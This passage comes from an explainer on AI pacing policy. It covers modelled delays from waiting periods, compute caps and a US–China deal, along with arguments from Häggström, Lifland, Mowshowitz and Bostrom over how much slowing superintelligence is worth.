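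AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a much larger slowdown. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and governments check that nobody is racing in secret. The forecasters call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though they try to predict what would follow if governments took their advice.

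Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, told Lawfare in August that he would now put strict rules at home before the deal with China. In the scenario, nothing important happens until that deal. He now thinks domestic rules would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. In *How to pace the US frontier*, his colleagues Lifland, Halstead and others (2026) give another reason to start at home: Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would also slow China.

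### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026) gives the estimates for waiting periods and the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Larsen and Dean give the estimate for a cap on research computing.

| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
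|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI R&D, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI R&D, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

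The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply the wait to every new model throughout the intelligence explosion. They are also very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project's model had given a very low chance to the acceleration that METR measured in the autumn. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait causing a 37-day delay. But it uses the same group's model, so it isn't independent support.

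The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Even a complete halt to research might not do much more. In the effort model, if effort quadruples every year and researchers stop all work for six weeks, a milestone two years away arrives only about three days late, because the work they miss now is tiny compared with the work they will do later. This assumes that the supply of chips and money keeps growing during the halt. If everything stopped, the delay would be the full six weeks. Amodei calls the six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could set Anthropic back that much in the race and still barely change the date.

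A waiting period works differently. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a simple version of the loop shows why. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the speed of progress at any time depends on the model that existed τ years earlier:

dA/dt = c·A(t − τ)

Here A is the quality of the AI and c is a constant. A then grows exponentially at a rate r, where r = c·e^(−rτ). A 60-day wait lengthens a doubling time of 12 months to about 13.3 months, and a doubling time of one month to two months. The rule hardly affects ordinary progress and has most of its effect when the loop is running fast, which is probably also why the modelled delays are longer for the later milestones.

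The effect of the computing cap is easier to check because the cap is a push in reverse. In the effort model, dividing effort by k delays a distant milestone by ln(k)/n years, the same amount of time that multiplying effort by k would save. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% reduces effort by a factor of about 4.3. If computing quadruples every year, the delay is ln(4.3)/ln(4), or just over a year, which is close to their own estimate. For a company that starts at 50%, the delay is about ten months.

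*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) recommends combining a cap on AI R&D compute with a waiting period before deployment, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period helps more in the long run.

Companies can steer the pace, but symbolic steps by one company change it by only days or weeks. An industry-wide rule might delay progress by months, and a delay of one year, the lower end of Amodei's "year or two", would require limiting most research computing. A government could speed progress up by about the same amount by merging the five leading developers. *AI 2040* gets its ten years by assuming that a treaty works, without calculating how likely it is to hold.

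### Too slow for some, too fast for others

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, waiting 14 days after each one gains 84 days. The published models give about half that, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors do.

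Lifland supports most of the proposed law but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI R&D and a serious attempt to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei admits that being a leading company gives Anthropic more influence over safety but also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low for that influence to justify the acceleration.

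The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the main case against long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it and about 1,400 with it. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching gives people longer lives on average when

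(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This sounds like an argument for a crash programme, but few people propose never building superintelligence, and the comparison changes if waiting makes it safer. Someone with a constant risk of death and 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. On those numbers, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces a 20% risk of catastrophe to below 18%. Even that overstates the cost of a short wait, because 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that figure, a fall from 20% to just over 19% would be enough.

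Amodei's extra year or two could easily pass this test if researchers used the time well. In Bostrom's own models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and an immediate launch is best when the risk is already low. He would often prefer to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study a finished system. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Anyone who also values the interests of future generations has a reason to wait longer, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little from a delay.

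Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, shares that worry and adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, once the speed of progress starts to frighten people. If nobody has worked out the details by then, he thinks governments will adopt a flawed version.
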